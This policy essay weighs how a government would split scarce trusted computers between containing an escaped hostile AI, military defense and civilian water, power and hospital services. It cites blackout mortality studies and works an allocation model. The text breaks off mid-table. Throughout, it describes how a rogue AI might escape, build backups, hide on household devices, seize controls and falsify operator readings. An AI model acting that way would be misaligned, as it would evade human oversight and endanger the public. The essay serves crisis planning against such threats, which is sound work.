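Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs by capability and by how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. In his view, the most urgent case is a highly capable AI that has just escaped and still depends on computers and networks that responders can identify. Each day of delay gives it more time to build backups that will make it hard to remove. But if trusted computing is already scarce, the AI has probably built many of these backups.

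The hostile AI might keep getting stronger anyway. In RAND's exercise, the agents had started to take over factories by the second week, and an AI that could make its own robots or chips would be harder to cut off from the hardware it needs. But the responders also get stronger as auditors train newcomers and analysts learn from captured copies of the AI. Shutdowns might also leave the AI with fewer working machines each month. Nobody has data on which side would gain strength faster, and that could change during the crisis.

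Defenders of the premise can fairly reply that delay can hurt people even if it doesn't help the AI. Gruetzemacher points out that containment measures do more damage the longer neutralization takes. If a country has shut off its networks and half its power, more people die each extra week, and removing the AI sooner saves lives. That is a reason to hurry the containment work, but it is also a reason to help the people the shutdown is hurting, so it can't by itself settle who gets the next computer.

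The premise that defeat would be worse than delayed relief is the easiest to accept and also the easiest to overstate. Permanent loss of control could mean extinction, which would leave nobody to relieve. But Gruetzemacher notes that irrecoverable cases would vary in severity and would not all end in extinction or catastrophe. Delaying relief throughout a shutdown that cut off food and water for billions would also be a catastrophe, so the premise can't justify every delay. A narrower claim is defensible, that defeat would be worse than the delay the containment teams are actually asking for, once the authority accounts for how likely defeat is with and without the extra machines. Simply multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can make almost any request look justified.

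### What trusted computing would add to containment

Whether more clean machines would help depends on what the containment teams would do with them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer also worked on RAND's Robot Insurgency report, and Gruetzemacher was one of his two peer reviewers, so the three works should not count as three independent opinions.

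The most destructive option is electromagnetic pulse, in which nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts it would work, because buildings weaken the pulse and nobody could know the real effect without trying it. As an extreme illustration, he calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. These would do enormous damage to power systems that people need to live and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Trusted computers would do little to improve this option, and the pulse could destroy any that were unshielded.

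A global internet shutdown could stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer finds that no single country could easily cause one, because the internet has few central points of failure and many of its operators are abroad. The AI might also find routes that people had not cut. The shutdown would also disrupt industrial control, finance, public safety and the armed forces. It would contain the AI at best, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet. Trusted computing would help because operators need clean consoles to cut connections and everyone needs another way to communicate.

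The remaining option is to fight the AI with specialized AI tools. One kind would spread through infected computers and use up the processing power that the hostile AI would otherwise use. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find the hostile AI and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A hunter under tight human control may be too weak to win, and one with the same freedom as its target might become a second AI that nobody controls.

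Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention matters most, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as splitting a network or cutting power to a data center. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply to much of the Class 1 work in Gruetzemacher's framework, where clean consoles would be most clearly useful.

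Even there, extra machines soon stop helping. If a network carrier has 30 engineers who can reconfigure its routers, a thirty-first console would only be a spare. Extra computers also can't supply the outside expertise and information that Smith and colleagues report the government would need. The premise that trusted computing improves the chance of containment may therefore hold for the first hundred machines but not for the next thousand.

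A defender of containment first could answer that a hunter/killer AI could use almost any number of machines. Vermeer suggests that whole data centers of dedicated computing might be its main advantage over an AI that has to scavenge, and might even make up for the limits people put on it. But at the earlier example's rate of 200 auditors clearing 500 computers a day, certifying 20,000 servers would occupy every auditor in the country for 40 days, and no hospital or water plant would get a newly certified machine in that time. Gruetzemacher would also save hunter/killer AIs for neutralization, since they cannot cut off what the hostile AI runs on as quickly as a shutdown can. He says recovery can already have begun by then, so the largest demand for computing would come after the strongest reason for meeting it first had lapsed.

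### Shutdowns that create the civilian need

Suppose the authority cuts power to a region to stop the AI, and the region's water pumps stop as well. The people there now need trusted computers because of the containment order. If the authority still serves containment first, it puts them at the back of the queue for restoring the water it cut off.

In all four runs of RAND's game, players doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems, and they wanted ways to shut down only the riskiest. They asked for estimates of their emergency measures' side effects and for plans that would avoid catastrophic harm to residents. They also said that fear of further attacks would make them more willing to act early, even if the action was disruptive. So in a real crisis, officials might order the shutdown before anyone had estimated its side effects.

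The best reply is to count the computers that protect people from a shutdown as part of what containment requires. If responders need 50 trusted computers to cut a region's power and 20 more to keep its pumps and hospitals running on generators, containment needs 70. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorize a severe shutdown if they know people will survive it, so preparing for the harm makes containment more likely. He thinks this preparation could also deter a hostile AI by making the threat of a shutdown more credible.

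This reply keeps containment and defense first by counting some civilian needs as part of them, and the authority would have to limit which needs count. A sensible limit would include only the survival functions that the order interrupts, for as long as it interrupts them. Without a limit, every agency would describe its needs as a consequence of containment.

### A priority with no clear end

Agencies that evicted the spies behind the SolarWinds intrusion still had to keep monitoring their networks. The final phase of CISA's guidance covered the 60 days after eviction, according to Alder, who edits a trade publication on health-data privacy. CISA explained that the intruder had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity", so a quiet network was weak evidence that the intruder had gone.

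If containment comes first until the hostile AI is gone, and nobody can prove that it is gone, civilian needs could remain second for years. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a surviving AI would probably keep quiet while its networks were down, and that people would be tempted to restore them. He describes leaving some containment measures in place indefinitely as one sure way to neutralize the threat. An emergency rule that lasted that long would raise questions about the powers used to impose it, as well as about how computers are allocated.

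The authority could instead decide when to end the priority for containment and defense by looking at how restored civilian services fare. Suppose it runs 200 restored plants under containment for 30 days and none is compromised. If the risks to the plants are independent and constant, it can be 95 percent confident that each plant's monthly risk is below about 1.5 percent, because 0.985 to the 200th power is just under 0.05. That would be a good reason to send more machines to civilian services while keeping networks cut.

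The result would not justify reconnecting the plants. An AI waiting for reconnection would leave all 200 alone in the meantime, and one that attacked them all on the same day would break the assumption of independence. The test works for the narrower decision because people get their water whether the AI is gone or only waiting. It also uses Gruetzemacher's concession, since it checks only whether containment is holding. The risk is that the authority moves trusted machines out of the search for surviving copies too early, so it would need to keep enough there to continue searching.

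### The extra premise for the armed forces

So far the argument supports giving priority to the people who contain the AI, many of whom are civilians. Extending it to the armed forces requires the separate premise that, without more trusted computing, they could not prevent a human enemy from doing harm comparable to the AI's or from wrecking the effort to contain it. The premise isn't needed for troops who must have clean machines to seize an infected data center, because they are already helping to contain the AI.

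The evidence for giving defense priority is thin, since it rests mainly on the RAND players' fear of opportunistic rivals. Using trusted computers to prepare for a war in the Taiwan Strait might even make containment harder, by damaging the cooperation with China that the same players wanted.

The premise is more convincing for a few military functions. A government that cannot trust its radar may mistake a fault for an attack, and an extreme measure against the AI, such as the electromagnetic pulse Vermeer warns about, could look like a nuclear strike to other governments. Clean machines for missile warning, control of nuclear weapons and direct links to other governments could prevent a war that would end any hope of containment. The same reasoning does not justify putting a fuel depot or an artillery unit ahead of a hospital unless an attack is under way or clearly coming.

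Military planners could reply, correctly, that deterrence needs forces able to fight and that a rival would notice if only the warning systems worked. But the armed forces start with much of the country's assured hardware, so the authority would need to know what they could do with an additional machine that they could not do with their existing stock. Bases also depend on civilian power and water, so some of the machines that keep a force able to fight may have to go to the local utility.

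## The argument for serving civilian survival first

A government could instead set aside trusted computers for water, heat and emergency care before giving any to the armed forces or the teams hunting the AI.

1. When certain services stop, people die within days.
2. Those deaths are nearly certain, while the gain from giving containment more machines is uncertain.
3. Soldiers, auditors and the engineers fighting the AI depend on the same services.
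4. The purpose of defense is to protect the population.
5. Therefore a minimum of civilian service comes first.

This conclusion is less demanding than the argument for containment first, because it would allow every machine beyond the civilian minimum to be used for containment. How many machines remain depends on how quickly people die when services stop and how much of the work staff can do without a trusted computer.

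### How fast people die when services stop

In February 2021 a freeze overwhelmed the Texas power grid and left millions of people cold and in the dark. The state health department (Texas DSHS, 2021) confirmed 246 deaths, counting only those that a medical certifier had linked to the storm. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 people died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses that got worse, for instance when dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped, and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Another 22 died on hazardous roads, which could have happened with the power on. But the strict counting rule may have missed many deaths. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate that the true toll was four or five times the official count, which was then 151. That implies roughly 600 to 750 deaths.

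A shorter blackout in mild weather did much less harm. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout, in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Over three days, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted, with a 95 percent range of 28 to 300, while Portugal had no clear excess. Spain's excess was no longer clear over the full week, possibly because some very frail people had died only a few days early.

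García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), who run Spain's mortality monitoring, were more cautious. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, they estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with a range that includes zero. They found a larger three-day excess starting on 11 of the 162 days they compared, so chance could have produced this one. The two estimates are close, but they count largely the same deaths, so neither independently confirms the other.

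Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, caused a far longer outage. By the end of the year, households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. The official death count was 64. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had died and compared the death rate with official figures for the same months of 2016. They estimated 4,645 extra deaths by December 31. The 95 percent confidence interval is very wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the households reported only 38 deaths after the storm. Relatives blamed about a third of these deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care, but the researchers could not check this.

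Death certificates give a lower figure. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 18,510 deaths from mid-September to the end of March, 1,650 more than in the same months a year earlier. This difference probably understates the toll, because many people had left the island. A study commissioned by Puerto Rico's government put the toll at 2,975. Many of the additional deaths were from ordinary illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes, and deaths from sepsis rose from 409 to 566.

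Konstantinoudis and Riou also collect results from earlier blackouts. The first four rows below come from their paper, and the last from Kishore and colleagues.

| Blackout | Rise in deaths | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, smaller outages, 2002–2014 | 2 to 6 percent | Following 1 to 3 days |
| Spain, about ten hours, 2025 | 2.4 percent | First 3 days |
| Tokyo, after a typhoon, 2019 | 11 percent | First 3 days |
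| Northeastern United States, 2003 | 25 percent, leaving out accidents | Same day or next few days |
| Puerto Rico, after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 62 percent | About 100 days |

The premise that people die within days holds for blackouts in freezing weather and for patients whose treatment runs on electricity. For most other people, the danger from a blackout builds over weeks. Losing tap water is not always fatal within days either. Most people in Puerto Rico survived a long interruption, evidently by getting water some other way. An authority has only days to get drinking water to people, but it may have longer to repair the water plant.

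In each of these studies, the hospitals lost power and computers at the same time, so the studies are weak evidence about how many patients would die in a hospital that kept its electricity but could not trust its computers.

### The claim that most Americans would die within a year

Vermeer considered using electromagnetic pulse against a rogue AI. In American debates about this weapon, some people claim that most of the population would die within a year if the power stayed off. If that were true, restoring the grid would take priority over almost any military use of a trusted computer.

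Puerto Rico is the closest comparison among these disasters. Kishore and colleagues' central estimate of excess deaths is about 0.14 percent of 3.4 million people in a little over three months, or roughly 0.5 percent a year. For most Americans to die within a year, the rate would have to be at least a hundred times higher. Even the top of the survey's range is only 0.9 percent a year.

People who believe the claim can answer that Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, its residents could leave, and some households got their power back fairly quickly. A whole country without power would have none of these advantages, and deaths might rise steeply once stocks of food, fuel and water-treatment chemicals ran out. This is a good reason to expect a much higher toll than Puerto Rico's, but it doesn't show that the toll would reach half the population. The claim is an extrapolation, because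 no large industrial country has gone a year without power, and it assumes that engineers would restore almost nothing in that time.

That assumption fits a pulse, which destroys equipment, better than it fits an AI that has taken over the controls. Pumps and transformers may still work if someone can operate them another way. But an AI could also use the controls to break equipment, which would make the two cases more alike.

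### What people can run by hand

On December 23, 2015, intruders broke into the computers of Ukrainian power companies and switched off part of the grid, cutting electricity to about 225,000 customers. One company lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information.

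According to SANS, the companies' field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. They restored all service within three to six hours, while the control system was still infected. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. The Ukrainian crews were also reconnecting local lines to a national grid that still had power. If the whole grid were dead, crews would have to restart power stations in the right order and keep supply matched to demand as they went, which is much harder to coordinate by hand.

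American water utilities had a similar test in July 2026. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that residents used water stored in a tank, and that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the joint warning that followed from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the method. The attackers used the internet to reach programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Utilities in at least seven states reported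 incidents. The effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports more than 30 targeted systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Most of the affected utilities kept running by hand, and officials in both states reported no harm to public health. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives a later federal count of more than 100 targeted systems, with reports from at least 12 states and no significant disruption. That description slightly understates the effects, since CISA (2026) had itself reported notices to boil water and "sustained manual operations", though nobody appears to have gone without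 water for long.

The attacks are good evidence that many utilities can lose their controllers and keep the water flowing, but weaker evidence that they could do so against a hostile AI, which might attack every utility in the country at once and keep attacking. These attackers mostly locked operators out, though at least one organization found that someone had altered the instructions its controllers run. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarizes research by the security firm Palo Alto Networks on an Iran-linked group that has learned to falsify the readings operators see. A worker who turns a valve by hand but reads the pressure from a screen still relies on the compromised computer, so manual operation is safe only with gauges and test kits that work without it.

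A utility may run short of labor before it runs short of skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has 12 pumping stations and 30 field workers, and that someone must be at each station day and night, which takes 2,016 hours a week. At 40 hours each, the workers supply 1,200 hours, enough for seven stations. At 60 hours each, they could run ten, but only until they were exhausted. If one trusted computer could watch five stations, the workers could run the other seven indefinitely on normal hours. A second computer would give the workers some rest but would not increase the number of people with water.

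Some operators have deliberately kept manual control. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had left remote technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. A town like his might not need a trusted computer at all. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practice manual operation routinely. Doing so before a crisis would take far fewer resources than auditing machines during one.

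### Which functions need a trusted computer

For each service, the authority allocating trusted computers should compare how well it would run with one against how well staff could run it without one. If the authority instead compares having the computer with having no service at all, it will send machines to plants that could have managed without them.

| Service | What staff can do without a trusted computer | What may still need one |
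|---|---|---|
| Town water | Run pumps and valves on site, test samples | Watching many distant stations with few staff |
| Electric power | Close breakers at local substations | Balancing supply and demand across a region |
| Food | Check thermometers, load trucks from paper lists | Coordinating deliveries to a large city |
| Hospital care | Keep paper records, watch patients directly | Scanners, laboratory machines and other devices that cannot run by hand |
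| Oxygen and dialysis | Move patients to places with generators | Power supply more than computing |

Food is also exposed, even though it looks the simplest to handle manually. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* reports that hackers remotely heated hundreds of grocery refrigerators in Europe, some to 49 degrees Celsius. Staff with a thermometer and a local off switch might have saved much of that food if they had noticed in time.

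The Texas deaths are a guide to where trusted machines would save the most people. Most of the victims died of cold. A trusted computer in the control room that keeps a regional grid stable might have kept their homes heated, assuming the rest of the grid worked, while one in the nearest hospital would not have. So a civilian minimum that aims to prevent deaths might put most of its machines into electric power and relatively few into individual hospitals, which would instead get fuel for generators and staff who can work on paper. A hospital director would probably find this unfair, and it could be the wrong choice for patients who depend on machines that cannot be run by hand.

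### Near-certain deaths and uncertain gains

The premise about certainty is that civilian deaths are known while the military benefit is speculative. The disasters partly support it, since they show that a long loss of power will almost certainly kill people. Estimates of how many died differ severalfold even for a single hurricane. It is much less certain how many of those people a trusted computer would save, because crews might have restored service by hand, or failed to restore it even with the computer.

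Containment poses a harder problem, because nearly certain deaths do not always outweigh a small reduction in the chance of a much larger loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 machines would save 500 lives at water plants and hospitals, but might instead slightly reduce the chance of a defeat that would kill 10 million people. Reducing that chance by one in 20,000 would also save 500 lives on average, so any larger reduction would favor containment.

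Someone who would serve civilians first can reply that nobody could detect an effect that small. An official who cannot tell a gain of one in 20,000 from no gain, or from a slight harm, has a poor reason to let 500 people die for it. This reply is convincing when the military requests spare consoles, but not when it requests its first ones, which might improve the odds by whole percentage points.

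Officials may also have to act before they know how many people have died. García-García and colleagues report that Spain's monitoring system stopped receiving death notices for a few days during the Iberian blackout. An authority that waited for mortality figures before releasing machines would act days late. Reserving a minimum number of machines for civilians in advance avoids this delay.

### Why defenders need civilian services

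The defense effort also depends on some civilian services. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that the July attacks showed Iran could shut off water to American military assets and data centers. The government had not yet said who was responsible, so this was one expert's interpretation of the motive. But whoever was responsible, a base that buys its water from a town is vulnerable to anything that stops the town's pumps.

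The same is true of the people who certify machines. In the earlier example, 200 auditors cleared 500 computers a day. If 40 of them stayed home to find water for their families, the country would clear 100 fewer computers a day. If ten computers were lent to get their city's water running, those auditors could return to work and would clear ten replacements within a day.

Taken alone, though, this reasoning only justifies serving places that are useful for containment. Trusted computers would go to the waterworks beside a military base or an AI laboratory, but not to a town of retired people. Someone who puts containment first could accept all of this and count those waterworks as part of the containment effort.

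The need for public cooperation extends the argument to nearly everyone. Gruetzemacher's example of an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices implies that containment may depend on millions of people keeping those devices off. Braun thinks the attacks could also weaken Americans' trust that their government can provide basic services. People who have had no water for two weeks, and see clean machines going to the army, might well reconnect their phones to look for help. The retirees' town matters as much as the auditors' city in this respect, because the AI could use a router in either. No government has had to ask people to keep their devices off for this reason, so any estimate of how strongly compliance depends on services is a guess.

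Most people would accept the premise that defense exists to protect the population, whether or not the people protected are useful, but it does not by itself put civilian requests first. People whom an invasion or a surviving AI would kill next year are also part of the population, and a machine used for missile warning might protect more of them than one used for water. States also defend things other than lives, such as self-government, and many citizens would accept some risk of death to keep it. The premise does rule out denying a city computing for military aims that protect nobody in it, such as holding a distant outpost for prestige. It also requires commanders to explain whom an additional machine would protect, which the operators of a water plant can usually do more easily.

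### Keeping the minimum from growing

A minimum of civilian service may start with pumps and generators and grow to include most of the economy. The deaths in Puerto Rico show why an honest official might let this happen. People there died of heart disease, diabetes and infections over several months. Preventing those deaths takes clinics and pharmacies, and also roads, fuel and some way to pay for medicine. In Kishore and colleagues' survey, 14 percent of households reported trouble getting medication, more than reported closed medical facilities. Each addition to the minimum would save lives, so there is no obvious place to stop.

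The authority can limit this growth by defining the minimum as a service that people receive, such as a daily amount of safe water per person. A utility that can deliver that amount by hand would then get no computer. Each reservation could also expire after two weeks unless the utility showed that it still could not manage without the computer. However, a utility that trains its staff well would get fewer computers than one that does not, so the authority might have to reward preparation in some other way, perhaps with extra workers or fuel.

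The other serious objection is that the AI may soon retake whatever the authority restores. Even brief service is valuable, though, when its output can be stored. Braham's residents had water while their plant was down because the town kept a full tank. Suppose a plant can pump 50% more water than its town uses. In six days of operation, it could fill a tank with three days' supply, if the town had one that large. The town would then have water without a break even if the AI shut the plant down for three days out of every nine.

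Electricity is much harder to store on this scale, and a patient on a ventilator cannot wait three days. Restoring these services may save few lives if the restoration keeps failing, which strengthens the case for defeating the AI first. A plant that the AI retakes can also be more dangerous than one that is switched off. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, told NPR that cybersecurity experts had made him consider that an attacker could burst a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate. If the authority cannot keep the AI out of a plant's controls, it may do better to disconnect them, send workers to run the plant with wrenches and gauges, and give the trusted computer to someone who can protect it.

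## How to divide a stock between claims that depend on each other

An authority with too few trusted computers can follow strict priority, filling one claim completely before the next receives anything. Alternatively, it can divide the stock at the margin, giving each computer in turn to the use where it would prevent the most harm. Under this second rule, the claim that comes first can change as the stock runs down.

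McKean, in *Economics of Defense*, an encyclopedia article on military budgets, criticizes priority lists because they don't specify how much each item should get. If a list ranks a laser first, a new bomber second and a better long-range camera third, the laser might get all the money, or money until another dollar on it achieves nothing, or just more than the bomber. McKean's rule is to make any shift of resources that yields more than it costs. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, treat both the share of a nation's resources that goes to security and how efficiently the armed forces use it as economic problems.

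"Containment first" has the same gap as McKean's list. If one more machine always helps the containment teams a little, strict priority gives them the whole stock. The authority could cap their share with an allotment, as the United States did with scarce metals in the Second World War. But to set the cap, it has to compare what the last containment machine would achieve with what the first civilian one would.

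Such a comparison needs a common measure. McKean concedes that an addition to a country's defense has no generally accepted value. Counting expected deaths makes the comparison possible, but it leaves out other things people fight for, such as self-government.

### Fighting and producing in the economics of conflict

Economists who study conflict have a standard model of this trade-off. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as interactions in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. In the simplest version of the model, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. Against a rival with one unit, a side has a 50 percent chance with one unit, 67 percent with two and 75 percent with three, so each unit adds less than the one before.

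In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) calculate how much each of two rival sides should arm. Each side turns its resources into guns or butter, and the winner takes all the butter. One more gun improves a side's chance of winning but leaves less butter to win, so each side arms until the gain from one more gun equals the loss. If they start with equal resources, each puts half into guns and can expect half as much butter as if neither had armed.

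If their resources are unequal, the poorer side spends a larger share on guns, and it spends everything on them if it has less than a third of its rival's resources. But the model has no minimum amount of butter that a side needs to survive. It therefore doesn't justify giving containment the whole stock, even if a country has only a few clean machines and the AI it faces may hold most of the world's computing. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) includes a minimum income that each side needs to stay viable, and finds that a balance between fighting and producing lasts only if incomes stay above that minimum and returns to fighting diminish strongly.

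These models support the general shape of the trade-off but don't supply numbers. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victory, even in wars between humans.

### A worked example with 100 machines

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose an authority has 100 trusted machines. It gives m of them to containment and the other s = 100 − m to civilian survival.

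- The chance of defeat by the AI is 0.4·exp(−m/20). That is 40 percent with no machines, and it halves with about every 14 that containment receives.
- Defeat kills V people.
- Failed services kill 10 million·exp(−s/15) people. That is 10 million with no machines, and it halves with about every 10 that survival receives.

Expected deaths are the deaths from each cause, weighted by how likely they are:

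D = 0.4·V·exp(−m/20) + 10,000,000·exp(−(100 − m)/15)

If defeat would kill 300 million people, the splits compare as follows.

| Containment | Survival | Expected deaths from defeat | Deaths from failed services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 million | 0.01 million | 120 million |
| 50 | 50 | 9.9 million | 0.4 million | 10.2 million |
| 76 | 24 | 2.7 million | 2.0 million | 4.7 million |
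| 90 | 10 | 1.3 million | 5.1 million | 6.5 million |
| 100 | 0 | 0.8 million | 10 million | 10.8 million |

At the best split, one more machine would save the same number of people in either use. Differentiating the two terms gives the number saved per extra machine, and setting them equal gives:

(0.4·V/20)·exp(−m/20) = (10,000,000/15)·exp(−(100 − m)/15)

Taking logarithms, with V in millions, gives:

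m = (60/7)·[ln(0.03·V) + 100/15]

When V = 300, the logarithm is ln 9 = 2.20, the bracket is 8.86, and m is about 76. The authority doesn't need to match this number exactly, because giving containment anywhere from 70 to 80 machines adds fewer than 300,000 expected deaths.

The first machine given to containment saves about 5.9 million people on average, while the first given to survival would save about 645,000, so containment receives roughly the first 45 machines. After that, the two uses are about equally valuable, and of every seven further machines, four go to containment and three to survival. Strict priority for containment is therefore right for nearly half the stock in this example, but giving containment all 100 machines causes 6.1 million more expected deaths than the best split. Strict priority for survival would be far worse, with 120 million expected deaths.

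A defense claim would add a third term to the sum, the chance of a war with a human enemy multiplied by the deaths it would cause. The authority would then give each machine to the best of the three uses. That would require estimating how much one more military machine would reduce the chance of that war or the deaths in it, and there is little evidence for such estimates.

### What extinction-level stakes change

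People who put containment first often argue from the scale of the loss. In this example, the scale matters less than one might expect.

| People killed by defeat | Containment | Survival | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 56 | 44 | 1.3 million |
| 300 million | 76 | 24 | 4.7 million |
| 3 billion | 96 | 4 | 17.5 million |
| 8 billion | 100 | 0 | 31.6 million |

If a defeat would kill ten times as many people, containment gets only about 20 more machines, because the solution depends on the logarithm of V. Above about 4.9 billion deaths, containment gets all 100 of the authority's machines. If a defeat would kill everyone on Earth, the formula gives 104 machines, more than the authority has.

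Even then, some machines would go to survival if the authority had more than about 110. Someone who counts future generations might value the loss at a thousand times as many lives, or 8 trillion. Containment would then get nearly 250 machines before survival got any, and the two would share the rest.

The result for 8 billion also depends on the hundredth machine lowering the chance of defeat by about 1 in 7,200. Multiplied by 8 billion, that is 1.1 million lives, more than the 645,000 that the first survival machine would save. But an effect that small may not exist. If containment stops benefiting at 80 machines because every engineer who can use one already has it, moving the other 20 to survival would save about 7.4 million people without weakening containment. McKean calls a change of this kind an unambiguous improvement, because one use gains and the other loses nothing. The authority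 can make it without first agreeing on how many people defeat would kill.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, studies a similar question about money. He calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that in some scenarios the best level of spending is over 20 percent.

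So a threat to everyone's life can justify using a very large share of a country's resources without justifying using all of them. But Jones considers how to prevent a disaster while there is still time. A country whose networks the AI already controls might reasonably devote a much larger share to fighting it.

### When containment needs civilian services

The formula treats the two uses as independent, but the people who fight the AI need water and power too. Suppose containment cannot function unless at least 15 machines are assigned to survival. With fewer, the chance of defeat stays at 40 percent no matter how many machines the containment teams have.

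If defeat would kill 300 million people, the best split doesn't change, because it already gives survival 24 machines. If defeat would kill 8 billion, the best split moves from 100 machines for containment and none for survival to 85 for containment and 15 for survival, with about 49 million expected deaths. Giving containment all 100 would now lead to 3.2 billion expected deaths. The best split is the same if a shortage of survival machines slows containment in proportion to the shortage instead of stopping it.

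An authority might not know whether containment depends on these services. If it sets aside 15 machines and there is no dependence, it adds about 18 million expected deaths in the extinction case. If it sets aside none and the dependence is real, it adds more than 3 billion. Setting aside this minimum share is therefore worthwhile if the chance of dependence is above about 0.6 percent. Someone who argues from extinction has to accept this conclusion too, because their argument also multiplies a small chance by an enormous loss.

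This reasoning justifies a minimum only for the services that containment workers and their suppliers use. A minimum for other towns must be justified by the lives it saves there or by the need for public cooperation. In the extinction case, the formula gives those towns none of a stock of 100 machines. An authority that still reserves machines for them either doubts the formula or believes it owes every citizen some protection, regardless of the total death toll. Both are respectable reasons, but officials who act on the second should admit that they are accepting a higher expected toll.

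### When a small containment effort achieves nothing

A containment effort below a certain size might also achieve nothing. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must stop the AI from prospering and spreading both globally and locally, so cleaning half the network may only move the problem to the other half. He also expects that an incident too large to contain by shutting down one data center would probably involve many AI systems or copies, so shutting down two or three is unlikely to be enough.

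Suppose that containment has no effect with fewer than 60 machines and follows the earlier formula from 60 upward. Suppose also that defeat would kill 300 million people. With a stock of 100, the best split is still 76 for containment and 24 for survival. With a stock of 60, all of them should go to containment, and expected deaths are 16 million. With 59, containment cannot succeed, so all of them should go to survival, and expected deaths are about 120 million.

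An authority that compares uses one machine at a time would never start containment, because containment saves nobody until it has 60 machines. The authority has to compare whole packages, such as 60 machines for containment against 60 for water and power. If it has only 59, it should also look hard for one more, perhaps by borrowing it from an ally or by freeing a trusted computer from a plant that workers can run by hand.

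Whether real conflicts have thresholds like this is disputed even in theory. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) reports that in Hirshleifer's model, the balance between fighting and producing breaks down abruptly once fighting becomes decisive enough. The balance survives in Hausken's own model, which accounts for the difficulty of getting group members to contribute. Containment teams that ask for a large minimum should therefore have to explain which task fails without it.

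### When nobody knows the probabilities

The 40 percent chance of defeat is only a guess. Suppose the authority knows only that the chance, before it assigns any machines, is between 4 and 80 percent. With 300 million lives at stake, the best number of machines to assign to containment is 56 if the chance is 4 percent and 82 if it is 80 percent. If the authority assigns 56 and the chance was 80 percent, expected deaths are about 8 million higher than if it had assigned 82. If it assigns 82 and the chance was 4 percent, they are about 2 million higher than if it had assigned 56.

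If it chooses 74, the extra toll is at most about 800,000, wherever the true chance lies in that range. Smith and colleagues report that RAND's players looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would want regardless of who had caused the attack. A 74/26 split is a low-regret response because it is never badly wrong, though it is slightly wrong in most cases. McKean warns that the system that performs best in one contingency may perform worst in another, and suggests redesigning the options to insure against catastrophe.

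Ignorance about how much each machine helps is harder to allow for. If adding machines lowered the chance of defeat only a third as fast, containment's best share would rise from 76 machines to 93, because the chance of defeat would still be high after the 76th machine and another would still reduce it usefully. If machines did nothing for containment, its best share would be zero. Evidence that clean computers help less than expected could therefore be a reason to send containment more of them or none, depending on how little they help.

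The authority could review the split every week as it learned from reports of how many servers each team had isolated and how many plants had stayed under human control. But auditors may have to certify machines again when they move between uses, so it makes sense to leave machines whose best use is unclear until last, and to put them where they are easy to recover.

### Using machines to certify more machines

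Auditors also need trusted computers, and their work increases the number available for every other use. Suppose the authority moves 20 of its 100 machines from other work to auditors, who use them to certify 5 more machines a week. Each week's 5 become available the following week.

| Week | Machines in use for containment and survival | Running total compared with 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
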